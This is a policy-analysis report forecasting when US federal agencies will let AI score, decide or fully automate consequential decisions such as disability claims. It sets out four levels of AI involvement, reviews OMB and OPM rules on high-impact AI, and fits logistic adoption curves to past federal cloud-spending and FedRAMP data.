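# Forecasting how fast governments will place AI in consequential decisions

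## What is being forecast

Governments decide many individual cases every year, such as who qualifies for a disability payment, which tax returns to audit, and who may enter the country. They have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to predict, classify or write, in this work. How fast this use spreads, and how large a part AI plays in the decisions themselves, matters to the people in those cases and to anyone planning the related laws, staffing or oversight. A forecast must first define the exact event being predicted, because AI can be used in an official decision in very different ways.

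### One claim at four levels

When a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies to the US Social Security Administration for disability payments, an examiner gathers the medical records, compares them with the rules and approves or denies the claim. Gathering the records is getting quicker. An agency official told reporters that a health-data exchange delivers complete records within seconds or minutes (Robles, 2026, *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing*). The remaining work is reading the records and deciding the claim, and AI can do a larger or smaller share of each.

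At Level 1, AI helps staff search or draft. A language model finds the spine scans among nine hundred pages and writes a summary with page references. The examiner reads those pages, makes the decision and may have the model draft the letter. This kind of help is already common. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists the common federal uses as answering research questions, summarising documents, preparing first drafts, transcribing meetings and revising text.

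At Level 2, the system scores or flags the case. For example, it estimates from past files that a claim has an 85% chance of meeting the rules and moves it to a fast queue, or it finds a mismatch with a pharmacy record and sends the file to the fraud unit. An examiner still decides, but the score or flag affects how long the worker waits and how suspiciously the examiner reads the file.

At Level 3, the decision rests mainly on the AI's output, and a person signs off. The system returns each denial with a page of reasons, and the examiner approves thirty of them in a morning after a glance at each. At Level 4, no one reviews individual cases before a decision is made. The denial letter goes out overnight, and an official opens the file only if the worker appeals.

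The same software may be used at Level 1 or Level 3. A summary that ends in a recommendation is drafting help if the examiner goes on to read the records, but it is the decision if the examiner does not. The level therefore depends on how an office works and can't be determined from the product's name or sales literature. Official assurances can also leave the level unclear. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own disability payments, has said AI will not replace its claims processors, and that a member of Congress passed on staff complaints that claims technology produces incorrect information. At most, the department's assurance excludes Level 4, because a processor can keep the job and do little except approve what the software recommends.

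### How the US government draws the line

Much of the measured evidence comes from US federal agencies, and a few names recur in it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules agencies follow when they buy and run technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress and has followed their use of cloud computing, which means renting computing power, storage or software over a network instead of running one's own machines. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, the Obama administration set up FedRAMP in 2011 because it was urging agencies to put sensitive information on private companies' computers.

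In this report, a consequential decision is an official decision with legal, financial, physical or similarly serious effects on a person or the public. Denying the worker's claim counts as one, but scheduling the examiner's meetings doesn't. OMB has twice included a version of this idea in rules for AI.

In 2024 OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10, created the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Both definitions depended mainly on whether the AI's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. An appendix listed purposes, such as deciding eligibility for benefits, forecasting crime and assessing asylum cases, for which OMB presumed that the rules applied wherever agencies used AI "to control or significantly influence the outcomes". Significant influence is a much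 lower bar than principal basis, so the presumption covered many scoring and flagging tools. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could override it, based on a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to tell OMB within 30 days.

A year later OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced those rules and merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. The test is still whether the output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health. The presumption now covers listed purposes only where the AI serves as a principal basis, and any "appropriate agency official" can rebut it by written notice to the Chief AI Officer. The 2024 list included determining who faces a financial audit,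 which bears directly on tax. The 2025 list has no such entry, although OMB describes it as not exhaustive.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the usual short account, that the test changed from "control or significantly influence" to "principal basis". That is a fair description for the listed purposes, but it leaves out that the underlying definition hardly changed. A fall in the share of uses that carry the label therefore need not mean that AI plays a smaller role in decisions. The two sets of rules correspond to the four levels roughly as follows.

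| Level of AI role | 2024 rules (M-24-10) | 2025 rules (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Helps staff search or draft | Normally outside | Outside |
| 2. Scores or flags cases | Presumed inside for a listed purpose, if the score significantly influences the outcome | Disputed; inside only if the score is a principal basis |
| 3. Main ground, a person signs off | Inside | Inside |
| 4. No person reviews each case | Inside | Inside |

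The disputed cell matters most. Of the 32 uses that lost their label between the 2024 and 2025 reports, Brookings found that agencies justified more than half of the removals by saying the AI was not a principal basis for the decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, is the most detailed official attempt to define where a principal basis begins. It concerns job applicants, but the reasoning also applies to benefit claimants. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, because the official's own review supplies the justification. If officials in practice approve the output without looking at the record, the use is high-impact whatever the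 procedure manual says. OPM calls this inquiry "functional, not formal". OPM developed these views in consultation with OMB, but agencies still make their own determinations.

That is close to the line between Levels 2 and 3, which is hard to observe from outside. OPM asks that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents alone. An agency could check this only by having staff decide a sample of files without seeing the AI's output and comparing the results. People also tend to favour a machine's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it, which OMB's 2024 memo defines as automation bias. An office can move from Level 2 to Level 3 as workloads rise, without new software or an announcement.

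Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects to the test itself. Anex-Ries told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that a tool that assesses a candidate and makes a recommendation will probably strongly affect the outcome, yet under OPM's reading it can still be exempt from the required safeguards. The objection also applies to forecasting, because counting only high-impact AI will miss much of Level 2, where a score can shape thousands of outcomes without being the stated reason for any of them.

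The federal label has other gaps. Under OMB's definition, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a count of high-impact uses mixes Level 3 with Level 4 and cannot show how many decisions reach the public without human review. Both memos exclude software that follows only human-written rules, so an agency could automate every benefit decision with fixed rules and report no AI. They also exclude AI inside national security systems, and so much of the AI used in defence.

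### Which events get a date

"When will government use AI in decisions?" has no single answer because it doesn't specify the level, the function or the amount of use. The Justice Department already reports using machine learning at Level 2, to triage threats at FBI field offices. For disability claims at Level 4, the officials quoted above give no date and would probably reject the premise that it will happen.

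The most confusing part of a forecast is the amount of AI use it refers to. One such amount is first routine use, when an agency starts using AI, at a given level, in the ordinary handling of real cases and not just in a trial. Outsiders can often date it because most agencies must publish a yearly AI use case inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires each entry to include a stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired) and the date when the use became operational or the pilot began. The listed stage may be unreliable, because the 2025 rules exempt small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, which gives an agency a reason to keep calling a working tool a pilot.

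Use in half of all cases is a different event, and it may come many years later. It occurs when AI plays at least the given role in half of the consequential decisions that a function produces in a year. Forecasters cannot date it from the inventory, because OMB's reporting fields do not include the number of cases. One entry may be a tool that a single office uses ten times a month, and another may be a tool used for a million letters. A count of entries measures how many uses of AI agencies are trying, and a forecaster who treats it as a share of decisions will be badly wrong.

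This report therefore forecasts when AI will first be used routinely, and when it will be used in half of all cases, at each of Levels 2, 3 and 4. The forecasts are mainly for US federal agencies, with other governments used as evidence. Level 1 gets no date because it is already common and a person still makes the decision. Across seven functions (benefits, health care, policing, immigration, tax, regulation and defence), there are forty-two dates to forecast. Nobody has the evidence to estimate each one separately, but keeping them distinct stops a forecaster from presenting the answer to an easy question as the answer to a hard one.

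### Base rates and the adoption curve

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters start from it and then adjust for what is new. If eight of forty earlier software projects had reached half their intended users within five years, the base rate would be 20%. The forty projects are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. The choice of reference class usually matters more than the arithmetic, because forty payroll systems would give a different rate from forty fraud detectors.

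For speed, the usual tool is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which adoption is slow at first, fastest at the halfway point and slow again near saturation. It arises when each year's gain is proportional both to the share that has adopted, p, and to the share that has not, 1−p. Early on there are few users to learn from; late on there are few holdouts left to convert. If m is the date of the halfway point and k the speed, then

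p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t−m))).

Dividing p by 1−p gives the odds, which simplify to e^(k(t−m)). The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is then

ln(p/(1−p)) = k(t−m).

The right-hand side is a straight line in time with slope k. This is practical because a line is easier to judge by eye than an S-curve when only the first few points are available.

Suppose AI handles 5% of an agency's cases at some level in one year and 10% two years later. The log-odds rise from −2.94 to −2.20, or about 0.37 a year. If the log-odds keep rising at that rate, the share will reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, in just under six more years, and 90% roughly six years after that. If the share instead keeps growing by 2.5 percentage points a year, it will take sixteen more years to reach 50%.

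The method has several weaknesses when applied to government. It assumes that adoption heads for 100%. If the law reserved some decisions for people and the ceiling were 60%, the same two observations would put the halfway date a little over eight years away, and with a ceiling below 50%, adoption would never get halfway. The formula also assumes that adoption only rises, but use of even ordinary technology sometimes falls. *Accelerating Federal Cloud Adoption for Modernization and Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2023 survey in which a few agencies were reducing their use of the cloud. Finally, the curve cannot date first use, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. First routine use has to be estimated separately, from how long agencies have taken to get a new kind of system from proposal to ordinary work.

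### Why cloud computing, and where it misleads

Cloud computing is a natural reference class because AI has to pass through the same institutions. The same agencies buy both, and Brookings notes that budget preparation begins a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. AI also goes through the same security review. OMB's 2025 memo keeps it under the existing authorization to operate, the formal approval that a federal information system needs before it runs, and FedRAMP now covers cloud-based AI. ProPublica found that the Obama administration had promoted the cloud in nearly the same language that the Trump administration now uses for AI.

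CSIS's *Faster into the Cloud* treats cloud adoption as essential to enabling new AI tools in government. An agency that keeps its case files on decades-old machines will struggle to send them to a model running in someone else's data centre, so delays in moving to the cloud also delay AI adoption.

The weakness of the comparison with cloud computing is that the cloud only hosts a decision system, whereas a Level 3 system changes where the answer comes from. If Social Security properly moves the worker's file to rented servers, the worker gets the same answer as before. We can therefore learn little from the history of the cloud about how claimants, judges or unions respond when a machine supplies the reasons for a denial, or about laws that name the official who must decide. Brookings adds that staff could understand and audit earlier technologies, including the cloud, whereas an agency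 may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit. AI also changes faster, so a pilot may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

Opaque reasoning should slow Levels 3 and 4 relative to cloud, while software that an agency can switch on through an existing subscription should speed up Levels 1 and 2. Measures of cloud adoption count spending, systems or services, not decisions, so "half in the cloud" is not comparable to "half of cases".

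The record of cloud adoption is best used to forecast the steps that both technologies share, which are winning a budget, buying the product, passing the security review and spreading it from one office to the next. Older software that governments have already allowed to decide cases is a better guide to the further step, when an agency lets the AI's output stand as its decision.

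## How fast federal agencies moved to the cloud

No official series tracks federal cloud use from its beginnings to 2026. Auditors, market researchers and the agencies themselves measured different things in different years, so a forecaster has to combine several short records. The clear starting date is February 2011, when OMB told agencies to use a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. Since then, the usual measure has been the share of information technology (IT) spending that goes to cloud services. The sources use federal fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

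### The audited years, 2012 to 2017

GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2014) compared what seven agencies spent on the cloud in 2012 with what they budgeted for it in 2014. The total rose from $307 million to $529 million, or from about 1% of the agencies' IT budgets to about 2%. Treasury had the highest share, which rose from 5% to 6%, while the share at Health and Human Services rose from 0%, after rounding, to 1%. The number of cloud services at the seven agencies grew nearly fivefold over the same two years, from 21 to 101, so a count of services would have overstated the growth in spending. If all the money went to those services, the average cost of one fell from about $15 million to about $5 million.

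Five years later, GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019) covered sixteen agencies, including the original seven. It drew on the IT Dashboard, a website where OMB publishes what agencies report about their technology budgets. The sixteen agencies reported spending about 3% of their IT money on the cloud in each of 2015, 2016 and 2017. The 2018 figure was 2%, but agencies last updated it between January and March of that year.

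That flat 3% is partly the result of a reporting error at the Department of Defense, which reported $1.26 billion of cloud spending in 2016 and $153 million in 2017. Defense officials told GAO that the department had misread the official definition of cloud computing and had listed investments that didn't use it. At the other fifteen agencies, the share rose from 2.4% in 2015 to 3.9% in 2017. Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs account for all of the increase from 2016 to 2017, and cloud spending at the remaining thirteen agencies fell slightly. Some of that increase may also come from changes in reporting. Veterans Affairs officials said they were still improving how they tracked cloud spending, and Health and Human Services, which reported $527 million for 2017, told GAO that it had not completed any migrations.

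The Dashboard also has longer records for the original seven agencies. Together, they spent 2.0% of their IT money on the cloud in 2015, 2.1% in 2016 and 3.7% in 2017, when a policy favouring the cloud had been in place for six years.

The true share was probably higher than 3%. OMB staff acknowledged that the Dashboard captured only a fraction of actual cloud spending. GAO also asked agencies to list their larger cloud investments individually, and the total for the fifteen agencies other than Defense grew from $296 million in 2015 to $1.2 billion in 2017. The Dashboard total for the same agencies rose only from $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion.

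### Counting investments instead of dollars

An IT investment is a line in an agency's technology budget that covers one system or a group of related ones. OMB asks agencies every year whether each investment uses the cloud. At the sixteen agencies, the share using the cloud was 8% in 2016, 9% in 2017 and 2018, and a projected 11% in 2019. An investment counts if any part of it uses the cloud, so a large system with one cloud component counts the same as a system that runs entirely in the cloud.

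The underlying counts make the rise look weaker. In 2016 the agencies had 567 cloud investments out of 6,951, and for 2019 they projected 663 out of 6,157. Nearly half of the increase in the percentage came from the smaller total, which shrank as agencies merged and cancelled investments. The rest depends on projected growth in the number of cloud investments. In 2018, the last year before the projection, the agencies reported 520, fewer than in 2016.

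That year OMB also changed the answers agencies could choose from, making "migrating to the cloud" a separate option, which GAO did not count as use. The Energy Department's count fell from 88 to 30 and Homeland Security's from 94 to 59. Energy officials attributed their flat share to consolidating investments, and GAO thought the new wording might explain some of the inconsistency across agencies. By then agencies had assessed 5,180 of their planned 2019 investments for cloud use, as OMB required, and about one in eight of these used it.

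### After the official figures stopped

Civilian agencies later stopped reporting their yearly cloud spending. Deltek, which tracks federal contracts and sells the results to contractors, noted the gap in *Cloud Computing in the FY 2025 Federal IT Budget Request* (2024) and called the old official numbers "wildly inconsistent" with its own contract records. So from about 2018, the best figures come from firms and think tanks.

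Bloomberg Government's *The State of Federal Cloud* projected $7.1 billion in federal cloud spending for 2020, although its separate figures for civilian and defence agencies add up to only $6.0 billion. The $7.1 billion is about 8% of the roughly $90 billion a year that GAO gives for all federal IT. For 2022, CSIS put cloud services at $12 billion out of more than $100 billion, or a little under 12%. Deltek (2024) counted $16.5 billion in 2023 and estimated $21.8 billion for 2024. The 2024 estimate is about 17% of the $131.0 billion that Deltek's *Federal Information Technology Market, 2024-2028* (2024) gives for all IT bought from contractors that year.

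That 17% is not quite comparable with the earlier percentages because its denominator leaves out the pay of the government's own IT staff, which raises the share. The 2023 cloud total is also broad, since it includes $4.6 billion for cloud-related engineering work.

Estimates based on budget requests are lower. To fill the gap in the official data, a Deltek analyst searched the descriptions of civilian IT programmes for cloud-related words and added up the budgets of those that used them. The total nearly doubled, from the $4.4 billion that DatacenterDynamics gives for 2020 to a requested $8.3 billion for 2025. By July 2024 Deltek's count for 2025 was close to $9 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Treasury's funding request for IRS cloud tech far outpaces other civilian agencies* (2024). That is 11% or 12% of the $75 billion that the White House (2024) proposed for civilian IT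 in 2025. The method counts a programme's whole budget even if it uses the cloud only a little, and misses any programme whose description doesn't mention the cloud. It gives roughly $8 billion for 2024. Adding the $2.3 billion that the Pentagon expected to spend, according to Deltek's *Department of Defense Cloud Budget Estimates, FY 2022-2024* (2023), brings the total to less than half of Deltek's contract figure for the same year.

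Data on federal cloud spending become sparse again after 2024. OMB withheld programme-level details for a second consecutive budget cycle, according to Deltek's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*. In its *U.S. Federal Cloud Ecosystem Report* (2025), the market researcher TBR expected cloud spending to start growing again in 2026 after a brief interruption caused by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) gives partial figures for 2025, covering only small firms, which held about a fifth of the market in 2023. Their cloud contracts grew from $3.8 billion in 2023 to $4.2 billion in 2024 and $4.4 billion in 2025, though civilian spending with them was flat in 2025. The best available figure for 2026 is an interpolation between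 Deltek's forecasts for 2024 and 2028, which implies that the cloud now accounts for about 18% of contractor-supplied IT.

| Fiscal year | Cloud figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1% ($307 million) | IT budgets of seven agencies | GAO |
| 2014 | 2% ($529 million) | Same seven agencies, budgeted | GAO |
| 2015–2017 | 3% each year | Reported IT spending of sixteen agencies | GAO |
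| 2016 to 2019 | 8% to 11% | Share of investments with any cloud use; 2019 projected | GAO |
| 2020 | $7.1 billion, about 8% | Projected agency spending | Bloomberg Government |
| 2022 | $12 billion, just under 12% | Government-wide IT spending | CSIS |
| 2023 | $16.5 billion | Contract spending | Deltek |
| 2024 | $21.8 billion, about 17% | Contractor-supplied IT, estimated | Deltek |
| 2025 | $8.3 billion, about 11% | Civilian programmes that mention the cloud, requested | Deltek |

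### Fitting the curve by hand

With the logistic curve, a pair of these percentages gives a speed and a halfway date, the point where the log-odds reach zero.

The seven agencies' cloud share rose from 1% in 2012 to 2% in 2014. Its log-odds rose from ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 to ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89, an increase of 0.70 in two years, or 0.35 a year. At that rate, the share would take another 11 years to reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, so it would get there in 2025. The same calculation on two other pairs of figures gives very different answers.

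| Data | Starting log-odds | Final log-odds | Rise per year | Halfway date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 1% (2012) to 2% (2014) | −4.60 | −3.89 | 0.35 | 2025 |
| Spending, 1% (2012) to 12% (2022) | −4.60 | −1.99 | 0.26 | 2030 |
| Investments, 8% (2016) to 11% (2019) | −2.44 | −2.09 | 0.12 | 2037 |

Rounding is the main source of error in the two-year fit. A reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a reported 2% anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. The yearly rise in log-odds could therefore be as high as 0.8, which puts the halfway point in 2018, or it could be zero, in which case there is no halfway point. The dollar amounts are more precise. If the seven agencies' IT budgets stayed level, the increase from $307 million to $529 million implies a yearly rise of about 0.27 and a halfway date around 2028. In the ten-year fit, the uncertainty about the 1% moves the halfway date only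 between 2028 and 2031. In the investment fit, using the exact counts instead of the rounded 8% and 11% moves the halfway date from 2037 to 2040.

The ten-year fit has a different problem, which is that it mixes two sources. The 1% was self-reported by seven agencies, and the 12% is a government-wide figure from CSIS. Agencies under-reported in later years and probably did in 2012 too. If their true share that year was 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.19 a year and the halfway date moves later, to 2032 or 2033.

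Defense distorts the investment fit the most. It held 44% of all the investments counted for 2019, and only about 3% of its investments used the cloud. Because every investment has the same weight whatever it costs, Defense's thousands of small entries pull down the average. Among the other fifteen agencies, the share using the cloud rose from 11.4% to 16.8%, or 0.15 a year in log-odds, which puts the halfway point at about 2030. That date is close to the one from the ten-year fit, but it depends heavily on what agencies planned for 2019. The counts for 2016 to 2018 alone, again without Defense, put it near 2039.

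Someone who fitted the curve in 2014 would have predicted a cloud share of 25% for 2022 and 41% for 2024, but the published estimates are just under 12% and about 17%. The ten-year fit implies 19% for 2024, which is close. Moving its final point to Deltek's 17% gives a rise of 0.25 a year and still puts the halfway date at 2030 or 2031. Dashboard spending between 2015 and 2017, excluding Defense, also gives a rise of 0.26 a year.

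Two recent records suggest that growth has slowed since. TBR's *Federal IT Spending Will Remain Robust in FFY25 Amid AI Prioritization* gives a civilian IT budget of $60.1 billion for 2021 and a proposed $75.1 billion for 2025. Deltek's keyword count rises from roughly 8% to 11% of those totals, a log-odds increase of only 0.09 a year. Deltek's forecasts imply even slower growth, with the cloud at $30.3 billion out of $156.1 billion, or 19%, in 2028. At that pace, the cloud would not reach half until the late 2050s.

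One possible reason is that a spending share has a ceiling well below 100%. Agencies will go on buying laptops, phones and network equipment, and paying people to run them, however many systems they move. If the ceiling is 40%, the same 1% in 2012 and 12% in 2022 give a rise of 0.28 a year. The cloud would have reached half of its ceiling, 20% of spending, in about 2025, and it would never take half of the IT budget. Nobody knows the real ceiling, but a modest one fits the recent figures better than a curve that heads for 100%. A ceiling also means that the 2030 date is only a guide to speed.

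A reasonable central estimate for growth in the early and middle part of adoption is therefore 0.25 a year in log-odds, with outer limits of 0.1 and 0.35. At 0.25, adoption takes almost ten years to go from 1% to 10%, and about nine more to reach 50%. Going from 10% to 50% takes 22 years at 0.1 and a little over six at 0.35.

### Agencies on very different curves

A government-wide curve predicts individual agencies poorly. Ten of the sixteen agencies increased the share of their investments that used the cloud between 2016 and 2019, four reduced it and two reported no change. The last column below shows the results of the logistic calculation using each agency's own counts for 2016 and 2019.

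| Agency | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 (projected) | Halfway date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | 17 of 103 (17%) | 39 of 111 (35%) | 43 of 114 (38%) | 2020 |
| Social Security Administration | 7 of 51 (14%) | 7 of 53 (13%) | 23 of 66 (35%) | 2020 or 2021 |
| Treasury | 11 of 299 (4%) | 17 of 286 (6%) | 28 of 273 (10%) | 2025 |
| Health and Human Services | 83 of 618 (13%) | 115 of 675 (17%) | 140 of 727 (19%) | 2029 |
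| Veterans Affairs | 5 of 33 (15%) | 3 of 41 (7%) | 6 of 62 (10%) | None; share fell |
| Defense | 146 of 3,245 (4%) | 73 of 2,689 (3%) | 88 of 2,735 (3%) | None; share fell |

Social Security's rise from 14% to 35% is the sharpest in the group, but all of it comes in the projected year. The agency had seven cloud investments in each year from 2016 through 2018 and then planned to have 23, so its halfway date reflects planned rather than actual adoption.

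Veterans Affairs' cloud adoption looks very different depending on the measure. The cloud share of its investments fell from 15% to 10% because the number of investments it reported nearly doubled while its cloud investments went from five to six. Yet the cloud spending it reported on the Dashboard rose from $28 million in 2016 to $287 million in 2017. Deltek later found a similar discrepancy. Veterans Affairs had been among the biggest civilian buyers of cloud services for years, but it came tenth in the search of budget descriptions, behind the much smaller Social Security Administration.

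Individual agencies also tend to move in jumps. Deltek described Treasury's route to the cloud as long and slow until the department awarded one very large contract, TCloud. Treasury's budget for cloud programmes then rose from $515 million in 2023 to $2.2 billion in 2024, which accounts for more than three-quarters of that year's increase across all civilian agencies. A curve fitted to Treasury's earlier figures would not have predicted the date of that award. Smooth curves are useful only for large groups of agencies, so forecasting a single agency requires looking at which contracts it is about to sign.

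### Counting security approvals

FedRAMP's records avoid some of these budget problems because they count the approvals agencies give to cloud services. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that authorizations at 24 agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, an increase of 137%. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reported a further rise of about 60% by April 2023, which would bring the total to roughly 1,480. Annual growth fell from about 50% in the first period to about 13% in the second.

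Spending did not slow in the same way. Estimates suggest that it roughly doubled from 2020 to 2023, though the figures for the two years come from different firms. Agencies were most likely buying more from services they had already approved, which would have made the number of approvals a weaker guide to how much they relied on the cloud.

The early figures also include existing use. In the 2019 audit, 15 of the 24 agencies admitted to using a total of 247 services outside FedRAMP, although OMB required agencies to go through the programme. Nine agencies were still doing so in the later audit. When an agency gets approval for a service its staff have used for years, the count rises without any new use. The count cannot show when adoption was half complete, because there is no fixed number of services to approve.

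### A forecast of half by 2018

In February 2016 the market researcher IDC predicted that cloud computing would take 8.5% of the federal IT budget that year, up from 5% in 2015, and could reach 50% by 2018 (Forrester, 2016, a news item on the trade site ExecutiveGov). The sixteen agencies GAO studied reported a cloud share of 3% for 2017, and CSIS estimated that the federal share was still under 12% in 2022.

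IDC's own numbers did not support the forecast. The rise from 5% to 8.5% was 0.57 a year in log-odds. At that rate, the share would have reached 22% in 2018 and half in 2020. Reaching half by 2018 would have required 1.19 a year, more than four times the rate agencies achieved over the decade.

The initial growth was also doubtful. Of the $6.7 billion IDC expected for 2016, $5 billion was in a category called "Other", which the government had added in 2015 for databases, shared services and other products that did not fit the standard types of cloud service. The three standard types came to about $2.1 billion, or 2.7% of the budget, close to what agencies reported to the Dashboard. Much of the apparent surge may have come from agencies relabeling things they already bought. When a steep rise coincides with a new category, forecasters should first recalculate the growth without that category.

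Checking the budget would also have exposed the problem. Half of the 2016 budget was about $39 billion, so agencies would have had to find another $33 billion for the cloud in two years. According to GAO, about 75% of federal IT money goes to running and maintaining existing systems. Even if agencies had spent all the rest on the cloud, it would have made up roughly a third of the budget.

Forecasts have also been too low. In 2019, Deltek's press release *Federal Cloud Computing Spending to Reach $9.1 Billion by 2024* forecast less than half of the $21.8 billion the company later estimated for that year. A wider definition of cloud spending may explain part of the gap, but the miss is still a reason not to put too much weight on Deltek's current forecast of slow growth to 2028.

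## What slowed the cloud, and when it reached sensitive systems

The growth rates above are averages across every kind of system, from public websites to criminal records. Consequential decisions depend on the more sensitive systems, so a forecaster also needs to know how long agencies took to move sensitive work to the cloud and what delayed them.

### From the mandate to sensitive data

The mandate dates from 9 December 2010, when the government's chief information officer set out its terms in the *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management* (Kundra, 2010). The plan gave each agency three months to name three services that had to move to the cloud, twelve months to move one of them and eighteen months to move the other two, so the final deadline was June 2012.

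OMB established FedRAMP, a shared security check for cloud services, in December 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) began running it in June 2012. Agencies were due to finish moving their three services that same month, so they had to choose and move them before FedRAMP was working. They also picked the services themselves and could start with easy ones. GAO found in 2012 that 19 of the 20 migration plans it reviewed at seven agencies lacked a required element, such as costs or milestones. Meeting the deadline was therefore weak evidence that an agency was ready to move anything sensitive.

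FedRAMP grades a cloud service by the harm a security failure could do. At the high-impact level, a leak, corrupted data or an outage could have severe or catastrophic effects. GAO lists law enforcement, emergency, financial and health systems as typical examples. This grade is unrelated to the label "high-impact AI".

| Step | Date | Years after the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| OMB establishes FedRAMP | December 2011 | 1 |
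| Deadline for each agency's three services; FedRAMP starts work | June 2012 | 1.5 |
| CIA signs a cloud contract for the intelligence agencies | 2013 | 2 to 3 |
| Deadline for bringing existing services under FedRAMP | June 2014 | 3.5 |
| FedRAMP issues its standard for high-impact data | 2016 | 5 to 6 |
| Defense signs department-wide contracts that include classified work | 2022 | 11 to 12 |
| High-impact services reach 17% of agencies' FedRAMP approvals | April 2023 | 12.3 |

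The entries for 2013, 2016 and 2022 come from public announcements and press coverage, not audits, and they give dates of approval or purchase, not of use. The intelligence agencies' cloud opened in 2014, a year after the contract. Parts of the Defense Department, by contrast, used commercial services for secret work before the department-wide contracts of 2022, which came late partly because the department had cancelled an earlier one.

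Sensitivity alone does not explain the order in which government systems moved to the cloud. Intelligence agencies hold some of the government's most closely guarded data, yet they bought a cloud about three years before civilian agencies had a common standard for high-impact systems. The CIA was buying for a small group of agencies with their own security officials, and Amazon built them a cloud isolated from its commercial one. Civilian agencies needed a standard they would all accept and providers willing to pay to meet it. This is only one case, but it suggests that the number of parties who have to agree matters at least as much as the secrecy of the data.

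For civilian work, the rulebook for the most sensitive systems came five to six years after the general mandate. Almost seven years after that, about one in six approvals was at the high level.

### Old systems that nobody had assessed

In its 2014 audit, GAO found that seven agencies had not considered the cloud for 67% of their IT investments. Most of these were old systems still in use, and the agencies planned to consider the cloud only when they modernised or replaced them. OMB had required agencies to evaluate every investment for the cloud, whatever its age.

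By GAO's April 2019 audit, the unassessed share had fallen to 16%, or 977 of the 6,157 investments that sixteen agencies planned for that year. The two percentages cover different agencies, and Defense lowers the later one because it had 2,735 investments, only 9% of them unassessed. For the original seven agencies alone, the 2019 share was 20% (367 of 1,850), still a large improvement in about four years.

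Agencies took a long time just to assess their systems. Homeland Security needed almost two years after the 2014 audit to show that it had assessed all its investments, and the Small Business Administration needed nearly four to get past 92%. Homeland Security then fell behind again, with 13% of its 2019 investments unassessed. Despite the rule, Treasury assessed a system only once it had decided to replace, redevelop or retire it, and its unassessed share went from 59% in 2014 to 54% for 2019. GAO closed its request for assessment dates as not implemented because Treasury was unlikely to make those decisions in the foreseeable future.

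GAO partly blamed the missing assessments for the small rise in cloud spending, but the agency figures make that hard to confirm. The State Department had assessed all its investments for 2019 and expected 18% of them to use the cloud, while Social Security had not assessed 55% of its investments and expected 35% to use it. Completing an assessment also does not fund a migration. Replacement schedules probably slowed the move more, since, as Treasury described, agencies reconsider an old system when it is due for replacement and otherwise leave it running.

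### Security approval

Kundra listed speed among the cloud's benefits, saying it "eliminates long procurement and certification processes". Two years later, GAO listed seven common challenges that agencies faced in carrying out the policy, and it listed federal security requirements first.

For most of FedRAMP's history, a provider seeking approval wrote a security plan and hired an independent assessor to test its service. A sponsoring agency, or a joint board from Defense, Homeland Security and GSA, then reviewed the results and had the provider fix any problems before granting permission to operate. Other agencies could reuse that review.

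In GAO's 2024 audit, five of the six agencies and eight of the thirteen providers questioned gave cost estimates for approvals between 2020 and 2022. Sponsoring one service typically cost an agency between $69,000 and $400,000, though the full range was $12,000 to $706,000. Veterans Affairs, which sponsored 27 services, put its average at $380,000, or about $10 million in all. The eight providers reported spending $12.4 million in total, with individual totals from $300,000 to $3.7 million.

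The range is wide partly because the respondents counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the independent assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million included its staff, contractors, assessor and infrastructure changes. The larger figure better reflects the cost of entering the market, because several providers had built their services for commercial customers and had to re-engineer them.

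A provider that the joint board did not select needed an agency to sponsor it, but some agencies wanted to use a service without doing the work of approving it. Five of the six agencies said they had lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a provider. Since agencies can reuse each other's reviews, each also has a reason to wait for another to pay for one.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. One provider told GAO that for several months after it submitted its documents, the joint board did not answer its requests for an update. As a crude measure, FedRAMP had 300 approved services in April 2023, almost eleven years after it began work, an average of fewer than 30 a year. Another 92 were in the queue. The 24 largest agencies had used those 300 services 1,478 times, or about five times per service, so reuse did spread the cost once a service was approved.

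In GAO's June 2026 audit, 15 of 24 agencies still reported difficulty getting approved services, although much of that evidence predates the faster reviews that began in 2025.

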